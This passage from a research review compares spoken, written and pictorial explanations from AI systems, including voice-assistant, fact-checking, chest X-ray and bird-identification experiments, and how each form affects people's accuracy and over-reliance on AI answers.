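Reading the paragraph took less time than listening to the single sentence, and readers were at least as accurate. Reading the sentence took about as long as hearing the answer alone. The spoken sentence improved listeners' accuracy by 7.5 points, but they took about 15 seconds longer per question than with a confidence score. Someone asking an assistant about a television series might reasonably prefer a faster, less reliable decision.

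The reading times suggest that people did not read every word of the paragraph. In the *Marco Polo* example, the confidence score, title and paragraph come to about 100 words. To read them all in 16 seconds, a worker would have to read more than 370 words a minute, even without spending any time on reading the question or deciding. Most adults read more slowly than that, so many workers presumably skimmed for the part that mattered, which listeners couldn't do.

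Listeners could replay the recording, but the times suggest that they rarely did. Replaying the paragraph would have added almost 36 seconds, and the typical listener decided about nine seconds after the recording ended. The recording of the sentence lasted 17 seconds, and the typical listener decided less than eight seconds after it ended. A reader can go back over a phrase in a moment, whereas a listener had to sit through another half-minute of audio. On the cost-benefit account of checking, people will seldom replay the recording.

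Readers and listeners differed even more in their opinions about length than in their accuracy. Over 85% of people who read the paragraph thought the response was the right length, compared with about 30% of people who heard it. González and colleagues report in the preprint that nearly 65% of those who heard it found it too long. When asked what Norby could improve, 78% of those who had heard the paragraph and gave a usable comment wanted shorter responses. Readers of the paragraph most often asked for the important parts to be highlighted (40%), and 27% of those who read only the sentence wanted more text. The percentages for suggested improvements are rough, because only 175 comments were usable across all seven groups, or about 25 per group.

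Ratings of the explanations' length were consistent with the accuracy results for speech, but ratings of their helpfulness were not. People may find it easier to judge a specific property of an explanation than to judge whether it helped them.

### Why a long explanation is harder to hear

Listeners hear words in a fixed order and at the speaker's pace, while readers can slow down, skip ahead or return to an earlier phrase. González and colleagues also cite findings that people recall less after listening than after reading, and that listening takes more mental effort, which makes it harder to stay focused.

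Some of this research concerns people learning a foreign language, so it may not transfer well. Lund found in 1991 that some second-language learners gained less from a second hearing than from a second reading, though the more advanced listeners did benefit from hearing the material again. In a journal for language teachers, Thompson and Rubin in 1996 put the best length for listening material at between 30 seconds and two minutes. The spoken paragraph lasted about 36 seconds, so it was not too long by that standard. In the preprint, González and colleagues suggest that the limit for voice assistants may be much shorter because people use them on the move and among distractions. That may be true of ordinary use, but it doesn't explain the result for workers who were doing only the task.

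Cognitive load theory, an account of learning based on the limits of working memory, gives a more specific reason. Working memory holds the small amount of information a person is using at the moment. A written sentence stays on the page, but a listener has to remember a spoken one while taking in the next. The educational psychologists Leahy and Sweller study this as the transient information effect, in which people learn less from information that disappears before they have finished using it. The disadvantage of listening should grow with the length of the text, and there may be none for a short text.

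The four groups' results fit this prediction well. In the *Marco Polo* example, the sentence about the cancellation came first. People who heard only that sentence could decide straight away, while those who heard the whole paragraph had to listen to another 62 words of mostly irrelevant detail. They could answer only about 20 seconds after hearing the useful sentence.

*Listening Ears or Reading Eyes* (Clinton-Lisell, 2021) pooled 46 studies that compared reading with listening in a total of 4,687 participants of various ages. The results are in standard deviations (*g*), and positive values favour reading.

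| Comparison | *g* | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Readers set their own pace | 0.13 | 0.049 |
| Experimenter set the pace | −0.32 | 0.16 |
| Literal comprehension | −0.01 | 0.93 |
| General comprehension | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Inferential comprehension | 0.36 | 0.02 |

Overall, people understood about as much by listening as by reading. Readers did better than listeners when they had to draw inferences from the text instead of recalling what it stated. The difference was 0.36 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen reader would do better than a randomly chosen listener about 60% of the time.

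Deciding whether to accept an answer usually takes an inference. Someone who fully understands the sentence about Saint Anthony of Padua still has to notice that nothing in it connects him with adoptive parents. The meta-analysis therefore gives some independent reason to expect readers to judge explanations better than listeners. But it does not explain why people did not do detectably worse when they heard a single sentence than when they read it, since judging that sentence took the same inference. Perhaps people can keep one sentence in mind long enough to compare it with the question, but not a whole paragraph. The meta-analysis's summary does not report results by text length, so it neither supports nor undermines this possibility.

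The results on pacing suggest that readers' advantage comes partly from controlling their own speed. When readers controlled it, they did slightly better than listeners, though the difference only just reached significance. When the experimenter controlled it, listeners did better on average, but the difference could be chance. In the 2021 experiment, readers always set their own pace and listeners never did, so the seven-point difference combines the effects of pace and of hearing the words. An experiment could separate the two by showing some readers the paragraph a few words at a time, at the speed of speech, and removing each phrase as the next appeared.

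### Whether density explains the poor result for the summary

González and colleagues suggest that the human-written summary was too dense for listeners. In support, they cite the time-based resource-sharing model, a theory of working memory that Barrouillet and colleagues tested in 2007.

According to this model, processing new information and keeping old information in memory both need attention, and a person can attend to only one of them at a time. Memories fade while attention is on something new, and the person refreshes them in the gaps. The mental load of a task is therefore the share of the available time that new information occupies:

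load = (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ) / *T*,

where *a*ᵢ is the time that item *i* holds a person's attention and *T* is the total time. Suppose a spoken sentence lasts eight seconds and contains four facts that each take 1.5 seconds to process. The load is 6/8, or 75%. With a fifth fact in the same eight seconds, it rises to 94%, leaving the listener half a second to refresh what came before.

This could account for the summary, which the researchers wrote to give the main point of the evidence sentence and more information from the paragraph in the same number of seconds as the sentence. It doesn't by itself account for the spoken paragraph. A text that is twice as long and has twice as many facts has the same load, because the number of facts and the listening time both double. The paragraph needs a different explanation, such as the transient information effect or tiredness.

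Workers' ratings give the idea some support. Workers called the summary long more often than the evidence sentence, although the two lasted about the same time. Of those who left usable comments, 52% asked for shorter responses after hearing summaries, and 22% did after hearing evidence sentences.

The *Marco Polo* example fits less well. Its summary gives a reason for the cancellation and a sum of money, but the evidence sentence gives an exact date that the summary leaves out, so a listener has about as much to take in from either. People also didn't take longer to decide after a summary (7.0 seconds) than after an evidence sentence (7.6 seconds), as they might have if they were still working through what they had heard. One example and a small difference in time add little support for density as the cause, but they can't rule it out.

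The model predicts that a dense summary will do less harm on a screen than in speech, because readers can increase *T* by slowing down. Testing this would settle the matter better, but no group in the experiment read the summary. If the summary still did worse than the evidence sentence when people read it, the cause would more likely be its content or the way Norby introduced it.

### Spoken search results

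Research on voice search had already suggested that text written for a screen works poorly when a machine reads it aloud. *Conversational Information Seeking* (Zamani, Trippas and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments on presenting search results in speech. In one, a 2015 crowdsourced comparison, people preferred longer, more informative summaries when reading and shorter ones when listening. The preference for shorter audio summaries was clear for simple queries but not for ambiguous ones, where people may have wanted more detail before choosing a result.

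In a later comparison, Vtyurina and colleagues (2020) found that people could still identify relevant results when they heard them, although listening took more mental effort and was a worse experience. The results for the spoken evidence sentence were roughly similar, as listeners used it as well as readers did but spent more than twice as long on it.

Vtyurina and colleagues recommend that spoken results avoid abbreviations, cut-off sentences, repetitive terms and a monotone voice. González and colleagues followed part of this advice by writing out symbols and adding punctuation to produce natural pauses. But Norby's responses were very repetitive. In the *Marco Polo* example, half of the 38 words in the response with the evidence sentence belong to a formula about the confidence score and the Wikipedia passage, in which only the percentage changed between questions. Readers could learn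 to skip the formula after a few questions, while listeners heard it 40 times. Shortening it would have saved several seconds per question without removing any evidence, and might have improved the results for spoken explanations.

Changes in the voice can partly replace highlighting. According to Zamani and colleagues, Chuklin and colleagues altered the pitch, pauses and speed of search results read aloud, and found that some kinds of emphasis helped people identify relevant documents. A spoken paragraph might do less badly if emphasis drew attention to the sentence containing the answer. But emphasis could also make a wrong answer more convincing. An assistant that stressed "30 teams play in the National League" would have drawn listeners towards the model's mistake.

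The position of the answer within a spoken explanation may also matter. People generally remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, and they may similarly favour the first and last results when they hear a list of them. Dense Passage Retrieval cut Wikipedia into passages of fixed length, so the sentence with the answer could fall anywhere in a passage. If position affects spoken explanations, listeners should have done worst when that sentence was in the middle. The 2021 data could show whether they did, but González and colleagues report no such analysis.

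They suggest giving a short explanation first and letting the user ask for more. Their results make this a sensible design for speech, since the sentence did better than the paragraph, and some listeners asked for more detail only when the model was unsure. But it would help only if people asked for more at the right times. Few people in the language-model experiments followed links, and few listeners here seem to have replayed a recording, so many would probably decide based on the first sentence alone.

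### Comparing options by ear

Consumer studies give a clearer idea of what listeners lose. Munz's *When a Voice Guides Our Choice* describes experiments, run with Vicki Morwitz, in which more than 4,000 people read or heard product information. Munz and Morwitz distinguish information that means something by itself, such as "brand new", from information that people can judge only by comparison. For example, people can't tell whether a dictionary with 20,000 entries is large or small until they learn that another has 10,000.

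People made less use of information that needed comparison when they heard it than when they read it. In one experiment, people learned how much of various ingredients a multivitamin contained and whether the amounts met recommended levels. Readers rated a good vitamin higher and a bad one lower than listeners did. In another, people were reordering snack bars that were out of stock, and the shop offered a larger, more nutritious and better-reviewed substitute. Most readers accepted it, but listeners were significantly less likely to.

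Ratings closer to the middle are consistent with poorer discrimination in the accept-or-reject task. If right answers seem less convincing and wrong ones less doubtful, people will accept fewer right answers and more wrong ones. To judge an answer, people also have to compare the question, the answer and the evidence. In the National League example, the listener has to remember that the question was about one league, hear that 30 teams play in two leagues, and connect these facts.

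Munz and Morwitz found that it helped listeners to hear explicit comparisons, such as that a product had 10 more grams of protein than the previous choice. An assistant could do the same with evidence, for example by pointing out that a quoted figure covers both leagues. However, it would then be writing its own account of how the evidence relates to its answer. If the answer wrongly gives 30 as the number of teams in one league, the explanation is unlikely to mention that the figure covers two. The comparison would be easier to follow than a copied sentence, but the model could change it to suit the answer, which it cannot do with copied text.

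These experiments are large, but they come from a working paper, and Munz describes them without giving the size of the effects. They also concern choices between products, where there may be no wrong answer to reject.

### Financial information and news

McAvoy, Creed and colleagues (2022), in *Investor decision making*, compared reading information with hearing it among people who invest their own money. The investors studied an invented company's shares on an Amazon Echo Show, a voice assistant with a screen. They all saw the share price, a chart and some main figures on the screen. One group read the rest of the information, which included comparisons with competitors and news headlines. The other group had to ask the assistant for it and heard the same words in reply.

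Investors who read everything scored 39% on a memory test, compared with 23% for those who listened to part of it. On questions about what the information meant, the readers scored 46% and the listeners 30%. The listeners also spent less time studying the information, 2 minutes 51 seconds compared with 3 minutes 15 seconds.

Each group had only seven investors, so the result is only suggestive. Listeners also had to request each piece of information, and those who didn't ask about the news couldn't answer questions about it, so some of the difference may reflect information they never heard. Most importantly, the test measured what investors remembered and understood. They didn't have to decide whether to buy the shares or trust anyone's advice.

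McAvoy and colleagues conclude that speech is worse than text for investors' decisions, especially for numbers, but could be useful if the replies were shorter and had fewer numbers. Their assistant's replies averaged 37 words, almost exactly as long as Norby's *Marco Polo* response with the evidence sentence, which suggests that length alone was not the problem. Many of the replies were strings of percentages over different periods, which the investors had to remember for a later test. Norby's listeners had to make one decision immediately and usually needed one fact for it.

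Listening may also change which parts of a message people use. *To read or to listen* (2023) reports an experiment on the calls in which company managers discuss their results. The managers' choice of positive or negative words influenced listeners more than readers, but only when the results were good. The proposed explanation is that listeners rely more on whatever is easy to process, unless bad news makes them examine the details.

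The American Marketing Association's *How Does Listening Versus Reading Alter Consumers’ Interpretations of News* summarises similar findings on news stories. Listeners have less control over the pace than readers, so they process a story more selectively and pay more attention to its sensational parts, which are often negative. Both findings fit the idea that people who can't keep up with everything focus on what stands out.

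The detail that stands out in an explanation may have nothing to do with whether the answer is right, as with the $200 million loss in the *Marco Polo* paragraph. Selective listening could also explain the poor result for the spoken summary, since the summary, unlike the evidence sentence, included the loss. González and colleagues did not ask listeners what they remembered of each explanation, which would be necessary to test this.

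### How the experiment differed from ordinary listening

Workers in the 2021 experiment had to hear each recording to the end before they could accept or reject the answer. In ordinary use, people can often interrupt an assistant or stop listening once they have what they need. Someone who stopped the *Marco Polo* paragraph after the first sentence would have heard the same evidence as the sentence group and saved about 20 seconds. The forced wait ensured that everyone in a group heard the same explanation, but it probably exaggerated the drawbacks of long spoken responses.

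Repetition may have further exaggerated the paragraph's disadvantage. Forty recordings of the paragraph last about 24 minutes in synthetic speech, compared with 11 minutes for the evidence sentence. Listeners could have become bored or tired, which would not happen to someone asking a single question. A steady fall in accuracy over the session would suggest this, but González and colleagues report only averages for each condition.

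Other features of the experiment made listening easier than it often is. Workers had to keep the task in focus on their screens and had no other task to do, whereas people often ask an assistant questions while cooking or driving. Distraction should hurt listeners more than readers, who can go back to what they missed. With enough distraction, even a single sentence might be harder to use when heard than when read.

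The voice was probably not the main problem. About 90% of listeners rated its clarity as good or excellent, and the evidence sentence did well in the same voice. Synthetic speech has become more natural since 2020, and better emphasis might make a paragraph easier to follow. But listeners still hear one word at a time, so a better voice alone should not remove the disadvantage of a long explanation.

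The experiment also had no group that heard the explanation while reading it on a screen, as people can with a phone or a smart display. Research on learning gives little reason to expect this to improve on text alone. Clinton-Lisell (2023), in *Does Reading while Listening to Text Improve Comprehension Compared to Reading Only*, found no reliable benefit from adding speech when readers could set their own pace (*g* = 0.06, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.19). Hearing and reading the same words could overload people's working memory, because they have to process the same information twice. The investor study also combined speech with a screen, but the speech replaced some of the text instead of repeating it.

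A short spoken answer with the evidence on screen might be more promising. The listener would get the answer quickly and could then read the paragraph to check it, which took 16 seconds in the 2021 experiment, compared with 45 for listening. People who use voice assistants because they cannot see a screen would not benefit. Zamani and colleagues note that very little published research on speech-only systems considers people with impaired vision, who may be far more practised at listening to synthetic speech than the workers who judged Norby's answers.

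## Written, pictorial and audio explanations compared

In the 2021 experiment, listeners judged answers about as well as readers when the evidence was one sentence long, but worse when it was a paragraph. *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making* (Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju, 2022) compared reading and listening on a different task and added charts. People agreed with a fact-checking system somewhat more often when they heard its explanation than when they read it, but the difference could be due to chance. The system was never wrong, so the experiment can't show whether either form helps people decide when to trust it.

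### Judging online statements with text, audio or charts

Robbemond and colleagues recruited 375 people through Prolific and asked each to rate four statements on a slider from 1 (not credible) to 100 (credible). The experiment used 40 statements from the fact-checking websites Snopes and PolitiFact, ten in each of four categories: credible, somewhat credible, somewhat not credible and not credible. A rating counted as accurate if it fell in the quarter of the scale that matched the statement's category, so random ratings would be accurate about 25% of the time.

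Five groups rated statements with help from a system, and a control group rated them without it. For each statement, the researchers chose figures that matched its level of credibility and put them into a template of about 55 words. The template gave the system's verdict, then the probability that the claim was true, the number of articles for and against it, and the average credibility of the sources. One group read this text, another heard a synthetic voice read it, and a third saw the figures as charts. The fourth group got the charts with the text, and the fifth got the charts with the audio.

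| What people got | People | Ratings in the right quarter | Average rating of credible statements | Average rating of non-credible statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 80 | 34.1% | 44 | 36 | 9 |
| Charts | 57 | 38.6% | 54 | 24 | 30 |
| Text | 62 | 47.2% | 60 | 22 | 38 |
| Charts and text | 61 | 49.6% | 59 | 21 | 38 |
| Charts and audio | 57 | 55.3% | 61 | 24 | 37 |
| Audio | 58 | 55.6% | 64 | 24 | 40 |

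The last three columns combine the two credible levels and the two non-credible levels, using averages from a master's thesis on the same experiment, Robbemond (2023), *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted decision-making*. The gaps are calculated before rounding.

Every group with text or audio was significantly more accurate than the control group. Robbemond and colleagues conclude that explanations improve people's decisions, but no group saw the system's verdict without an explanation, so the verdict alone might have produced the whole improvement. The probability in the template always fell in the correct quarter of the scale, so anyone who set the slider to that number would have been accurate every time. The rest of the template gave people little to check, because it gave the number of articles without quoting any of them.

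Charts alone were not significantly better than no help (*p* = 0.32), perhaps more because they lacked a stated verdict than because they were pictures. The text and audio both opened with the verdict in words, but the charts, as Robbemond and colleagues describe them, showed only the figures. People had to work out for themselves that a bar at 60%, for example, meant "somewhat credible".

### How much better audio did than text

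The text and audio groups received the same words, so comparing them is a fair test of reading against listening. The share of accurate ratings was 8.4 percentage points higher in the audio group, but Robbemond and colleagues report no direct test of this difference. The published figures imply that 129 of 232 ratings were accurate in the audio group and 117 of 248 in the text group. For these counts, the test that the researchers used to compare each group with the control group gives a *p*-value of about 0.08, well above the 0.0033 threshold they set after allowing for 15 comparisons. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 17 points.

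Adding the two groups that also saw charts makes the case for audio slightly stronger. Across both pairs of groups, 55.4% of ratings were accurate with audio and 48.4% with text. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. This calculation does not adjust for the number of comparisons. It also treats each person's four ratings as if they came from four different people, which could make the result look more certain than it is.

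Even if the difference is real, listeners may not have judged the statements better. The audio group's average rating was two to six points higher than the text group's at all four levels of credibility, including for statements that were not credible. At the top three levels, most people who missed the right quarter had rated the statement too low. For example, half of the readers gave "somewhat not credible" statements a rating of 22 or less, when the right quarter started at 26. These ratings counted as errors, although the readers were right to doubt the statements. Higher ratings overall would therefore raise accuracy without any improvement in judgement. The gap between ratings of credible and non-credible statements was almost the same with audio (40 points) as with text (38).

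The result fits the 2021 finding that people can use a short spoken explanation as well as a written one. The template was about 55 words, longer than the spoken evidence sentence in that experiment, but the verdict was in its first sentence. A listener who remembered only that sentence would still have known which quarter of the scale to choose. Listeners took longer, which Robbemond attributes to the length of the recordings.

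### Why agreement is not trust calibration

The system was always right in this experiment, so a group that believed everything it produced would have had a perfect score. Accuracy here therefore measures only how closely people agreed with the system.

People agreed with the system more as they went along. Across all groups, 35.5% of first ratings were accurate, compared with 63.2% of fourth ratings. The statements appeared in random order, so the later ones were not easier. Robbemond and colleagues note that the change was strongest among people whose first rating was far from the system's, though those people's ratings also had the most room to change. If the system had made mistakes, the same habit of agreeing would have led people to accept some of them. The experiment can't show whether listeners would have accepted more of them than readers.

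Robbemond and colleagues did not test wrong assessments or assessments without explanations, and they suggest both for future work. Those tests need real people, because the programmer of a simulation has to specify how users respond to a voice. If the programmer assumes that hearing an explanation makes users more careful, the simulated users will decide more carefully, whether or not real listeners would.

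### Written explanations and heatmaps for chest X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared written and pictorial explanations from an AI that was wrong 30% of the time. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each person examined 80 X-rays with some information about the patient. The AI suggested a single finding for each X-ray, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was not present, maybe present or definitely present. The top fifth of participants earned double pay.

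Each participant saw 20 X-rays in each of four conditions: the AI's suggestion alone, with a saliency map, with a written explanation, or with both. A saliency map is a heatmap laid over the image to mark the regions that most influenced the model. The written explanations described the visible evidence for the finding, including where it was and how certain it looked. The model learned to write them from sentences in real radiology reports. Kayser and colleagues told participants that each condition used a different AI, although the same model made all the suggestions.

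Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, people given only a written explanation were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than people given both a written explanation and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than people given only a heatmap (*p* < 0.05 for each). These differences measure over-reliance, because people could only get a false suggestion wrong by agreeing with it.

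People agreed with the AI in 67.3% of cases when they had a written explanation, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other types, a difference of 3.5 points. If written explanations raised acceptance of wrong suggestions by about 7 points, that accounts for about 2 points of the difference, because 30% of suggestions were wrong. The remaining 1.5 points would come from the 70% that were right, so acceptance of those would have risen by only about 2 points. By this rough estimate, written explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI and slightly worse at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

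Kayser and colleagues conclude that written explanations lead to "severe overreliance". The evidence that they were worse than heatmaps is stronger than the evidence that they were worse than no explanation. Compared with showing the AI's suggestion alone, Kayser and colleagues report a significant difference only when the suggestion was wrong but the explanation contained mostly correct information. In those cases, people were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI if they read the explanation. The AI was wrong on about 24 of the 80 images, and only some of those had explanations of this kind, so the result depends on a small number of X-rays. They also note that some of their effects are no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

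In the comparison of text and audio, everyone got the same words, but sentences and heatmaps differ in information as well as form. A heatmap shows where the model found its evidence but not what it found there. A sentence can name a feature and give a degree of certainty. If people do better with one than the other, the reason may be the information rather than the form.

### When the explanation itself is wrong

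An explanation can contain errors even if the suggestion is right, and it can be largely correct even if the suggestion is wrong. For example, it might accurately describe a cloudy patch in the lower lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. In the X-ray experiment, three radiologists used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate how much correct information each explanation contained. These ratings don't measure how faithful the explanations are to the model's reasoning.

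Kayser and colleagues included these ratings in their statistical model. For each kind of explanation, it can be written as

log-odds of a correct decision = *a* + *bS* + *cE* + *dSE* + person + image,

where *S* is 1 if the suggestion is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *E* is the correctness of the explanation. The last two terms allow for differences in people's skill and images' difficulty. When the suggestion is wrong, each extra point of correctness changes the log-odds by *c*, and when it is right, by *c* + *d*. If people take a good explanation as a sign that the suggestion is right, *c* will be negative and *c* + *d* positive.

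More accurate explanations helped people when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong, and this pattern was stronger for heatmaps than for written explanations. Kayser and colleagues separated cases where the explanation's quality matched the suggestion's (both good or both poor) from cases where it did not. When the quality matched, people were right about 84% of the time with both a heatmap and a written explanation, 79% with a heatmap alone, 77% with no explanation and 76.5% with a written explanation alone. The advantage of having both remained significant after correction for multiple tests. When the quality did not match, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with heatmaps and by 3.9 points with both, though the 3.9-point drop could be due to chance (*p* = 0.06).

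Kayser and colleagues recommend combining words and heatmaps based on the results in the matching cases. A doctor using such a system could not identify those cases without knowing whether the suggestion was right. Across all the cases, the combination did not significantly improve accuracy. The researchers chose the X-rays to give an even spread of good and poor explanations, so the balance in a hospital could be better or worse.

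In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference between words and pictures in a bird-identification experiment. Their 136 participants named the species in each of 12 photographs, then saw the AI's answer with an explanation and gave a final answer. One group read a description of the bird's features, and the other saw the three photographs that the AI rated most similar. The AI was right on half of the birds. Half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones came with a correct explanation, meaning one that fitted the species the AI had named.

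The researchers counted a description as incorrect if it contained at least one factual error, such as giving a Cerulean Warbler a grey head. They counted a set of photographs as incorrect if at least two showed a different species from the one the AI named. In one case, the AI mistook a Tennessee Warbler for an Orange-crowned Warbler, but all three photographs showed Tennessee Warblers. This set counted as incorrect because it did not match the AI's answer, even though it showed the correct species.

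This may help to explain how experts responded when the AI was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues used a short quiz to divide participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. When experts had first named a bird correctly and the AI then gave a wrong answer, they kept their own answer 57% of the time if the photographs did not fit the AI's answer, but only 29% of the time if they did. Three matching photographs evidently made a wrong answer convincing. With written descriptions, experts kept their own answer nine percentage points more often when the description was correct, a much smaller difference in the opposite direction.

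Photographs also mattered more to non-experts. When non-experts had been wrong and the AI was right, the share who switched to its answer was 26 percentage points higher with correct photographs than with incorrect ones. With written descriptions, the difference was only three points. Non-experts can easily notice a photograph of an obviously different bird, but they may not know what colour a warbler's head should be.

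In both experiments, the quality of an explanation affected people's decisions more when it was pictorial than when it was written. That is useful only if good explanations come with right answers more often than with wrong ones. Spitzer and colleagues made correct explanations equally common for right and wrong answers, so people could gain nothing, on average, from paying attention to whether an explanation was correct. Kayser and colleagues found that explanations for wrong suggestions usually contained much less correct information. In such a system, noticing a poor explanation should help people catch errors, and pictures may make that easier.

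### Experts and non-experts

The bird experiment also shows that people with and without expertise can use the same AI differently. The AI was designed to be 50% accurate.

| | Correct before seeing the AI's answer | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, written description | 48.2% | 56.9% |
| Experts, photographs | 45.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-experts, written description | 6.3% | 45.8% |
| Non-experts, photographs | 8.3% | 43.0% |

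Experts and the AI together did better than either alone. Non-experts improved far more but still scored slightly below the AI, so they would have done better by copying its every answer. Their gain is weak evidence that the explanations helped, because the AI's answer alone might have been just as useful to someone who could name hardly any of the birds. Spitzer and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's answers without an explanation, so they could not test this.

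Spitzer and colleagues found that the form of the explanation had no direct effect on accuracy or on how often people adopted right advice or resisted wrong advice. They also found that people who prefer to think in words gained less from photographs than other people did (*p* = 0.044). But they tested 18 hypotheses, and we would expect about one to reach this level by chance.

The results for non-experts who resisted wrong advice are especially uncertain. Before seeing the AI's answer, non-experts named only 21 birds correctly in the written group and 25 in the photograph group. The AI then gave wrong advice on only some of those birds, so there are very few decisions from which to calculate how often non-experts kept a right answer. Spitzer and colleagues report that the correctness of the explanation made no difference to these people, but the experiment could not have detected even a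 large difference.

### The forms people prefer

After finishing all four conditions of the X-ray experiment, 78% of participants ranked the AI with written explanations first or second, compared with 23% for the AI with heatmaps and 63% for the AI with both. The AI with heatmaps ranked below the one with no explanations. Participants also thought it was 17% less accurate than the AI with written explanations, although the two were equally accurate. Yet when the AI was wrong, people made better decisions with heatmaps than with written explanations.

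Kayser and colleagues also asked people after each X-ray how useful the explanation had been. People gave higher ratings when they had decided correctly, so the ratings were some guide to whether an explanation had helped. They also gave higher ratings when they agreed with the AI, especially if the explanation included text. An explanation that persuades someone to accept a wrong suggestion can therefore seem useful to them.

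In the experiment on online statements, trust questionnaire scores averaged 56.7 with text and 56.3 with audio, and the six groups did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.22). The control group, which had no help from the system, scored 57.4, according to Robbemond's thesis. Since people scored about the same whether or not they had used the system, the questionnaire probably measured their attitude to automation in general. Robbemond and colleagues conclude that people reported more trust when explanations were present, but their own test does not support this.

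In *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking*, Łajewska, Spina and colleagues (2024) asked 160 Mechanical Turk workers to rate short answers from a conversational search system. Some answers came with explanations that gave their source, the system's confidence and a warning about possible limitations, such as covering only one side of a debate. The system presented the confidence and the warning either in words in its reply or as visual elements on the screen.

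Łajewska and colleagues found no significant advantage for either form and suggest that the format may not be critical. Their evidence is weak. They divided the participants among ten conditions, or about 16 people in each if the groups were equal, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference. They also measured how useful people found the answers, not whether people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones.

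The researchers put errors into some of the answers and some of the explanations. People gave lower ratings when the explanations were faulty, but errors in the answers seemed to make little difference. They noticed when the system's stated confidence differed from their own, but not when a warning about limitations was irrelevant. If people rate a flawed answer as highly as a sound one, the explanation, whether in words or pictures, has not helped them see the flaw.

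### People who rely on speech

People who can use both text and speech can choose whichever works better, but many blind people, and some with low vision, use computers mainly through speech. The experiments on X-rays and birds don't apply to them directly, because both tasks required people to examine an image. The experiment on online statements may have included people who regularly listen to synthetic speech, but Robbemond and colleagues asked participants only about age, gender and education, so we can't tell whether such people judged the spoken explanations differently.

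A screen reader, software that reads a display aloud, lets people choose the speed and return to earlier sentences. With those controls and years of practice, someone might follow a spoken paragraph as well as a sighted person follows a written one. An experiment to test this would need to let participants use their own software and settings, and include enough wrong answers from the model to measure how often participants accept them.

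Sighted people can also check a written explanation against a picture, as the participants who had both words and heatmaps could. A spoken description of the heatmap might not preserve this advantage. If the same model wrote both the explanation and the description, a listener would have two accounts from one source and no image to compare them with. A quoted passage from an independent document would be a better second source, because a listener can check the answer against it.

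## Whether a voice makes an answer more believable

Listeners can't look back at a spoken explanation, which makes a long one harder to check. A voice might also make an answer more believable, whatever the evidence for it. These two effects should change people's decisions in different ways. If speech only makes evidence harder to use, listeners will accept fewer right answers and more wrong ones than readers do, and *d′* will fall. If a voice only makes answers more believable, listeners will accept more of both, so *c* will fall while *d′* stays the same.

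Most researchers who study the believability of voices have asked people how credible an answer seemed or whether a recommendation appealed to them. Few have recorded whether people rejected wrong answers.

### The same search result as text and as speech

Gaiser and Utz (2024), in *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, asked 399 people living in Germany to judge answers from a new search tool called Yoursearch. For one group, the tool was a search engine, and they read each answer as a single search result. For the other, it was a smart speaker, and they heard the same words in the voice of Amazon's assistant, Alexa. Gaiser and Utz repeated the experiment with 398 other people and registered their plans for both experiments in advance.

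Each participant judged six answers: two about health, two about facts such as the number of bones in the body, and two about what to do in a situation such as meeting a wolf. In each pair, one answer was accurate and the other contained false information, such as advice to feed the wolf. Participants rated how well the words "authentic", "believable" and "accurate" described each answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. These ratings measure belief, but participants didn't have to decide whether to accept or reject an answer.

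In the first experiment, listeners gave an average rating of 5.66 and readers gave 5.44. In the second, the averages were 5.75 and 5.54. Both differences were statistically significant but small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.26 and 0.25). A randomly chosen listener would have given a higher average rating than a randomly chosen reader about 57% of the time.

The table separates accurate answers from inaccurate ones. The ratings come from the published statistical models and differ by less than 0.1 from the averages in the paper's text.

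| | Read, first experiment | Heard, first experiment | Read, second experiment | Heard, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 5.73 | 5.85 | 5.75 | 5.86 |
| Inaccurate answers | 5.16 | 5.49 | 5.25 | 5.55 |
| Difference | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

Hearing an answer instead of reading it raised the ratings of inaccurate answers by about 0.3 points and those of accurate answers by only about 0.1, which could be chance. Listeners therefore distinguished less between accurate and inaccurate answers than readers did, a significant difference in both experiments (*p* = 0.009 and *p* = 0.013). Ratings of accurate and inaccurate answers were 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations apart for readers and about 0.3 for listeners. This resembles a fall in the ability to tell the two kinds of answer apart (*d′*) more than a general rise in belief.

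However, ratings of accurate answers had less room to rise. Their averages were already near 5.8 out of 7, so many people may have been giving the top rating, which would make the voice's effect on accurate answers look smaller than it was. Each participant also judged only three inaccurate answers, and the statistical models account for differences between people but not between answers. One false statement that was unusually hard to catch by ear could have strongly influenced the result in both experiments, because the second reused the material from the first.

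Readers were hardly sceptical either, rating false answers about 5.2 out of 7 on average. In *Hearing or Reading*, a short article for a general audience, Utz describes false information as "far more credible" when a voice assistant reads it out, but the measured difference is too small to justify that wording.

Utz offers two explanations. People may assume that what they hear in a conversation with a human-like voice is true, as they usually do with another person. Spoken language is also harder to process than text, which people can reread to find inconsistencies. Her example is an answer about appendicitis that lists the most common symptoms and then claims that about 80% of patients don't have them. A listener has to remember the first sentence to notice the contradiction. Gaiser and Utz did not measure mental effort or how human the voice seemed, so their experiments can't separate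 the two explanations.

### Answers without a source

Each answer was randomly assigned a reputable source, such as a public authority, a less reputable one, such as a lifestyle magazine, or no source. Listeners and readers both gave lower ratings to answers from less reputable sources. They seemed to differ in how they rated answers with no source.

| | Read, first experiment | Heard, first experiment | Read, second experiment | Heard, second experiment |
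|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputable source | 5.65 | 5.80 | 5.60 | 5.81 |
| No source | 5.37 | 5.79 | 5.58 | 5.91 |

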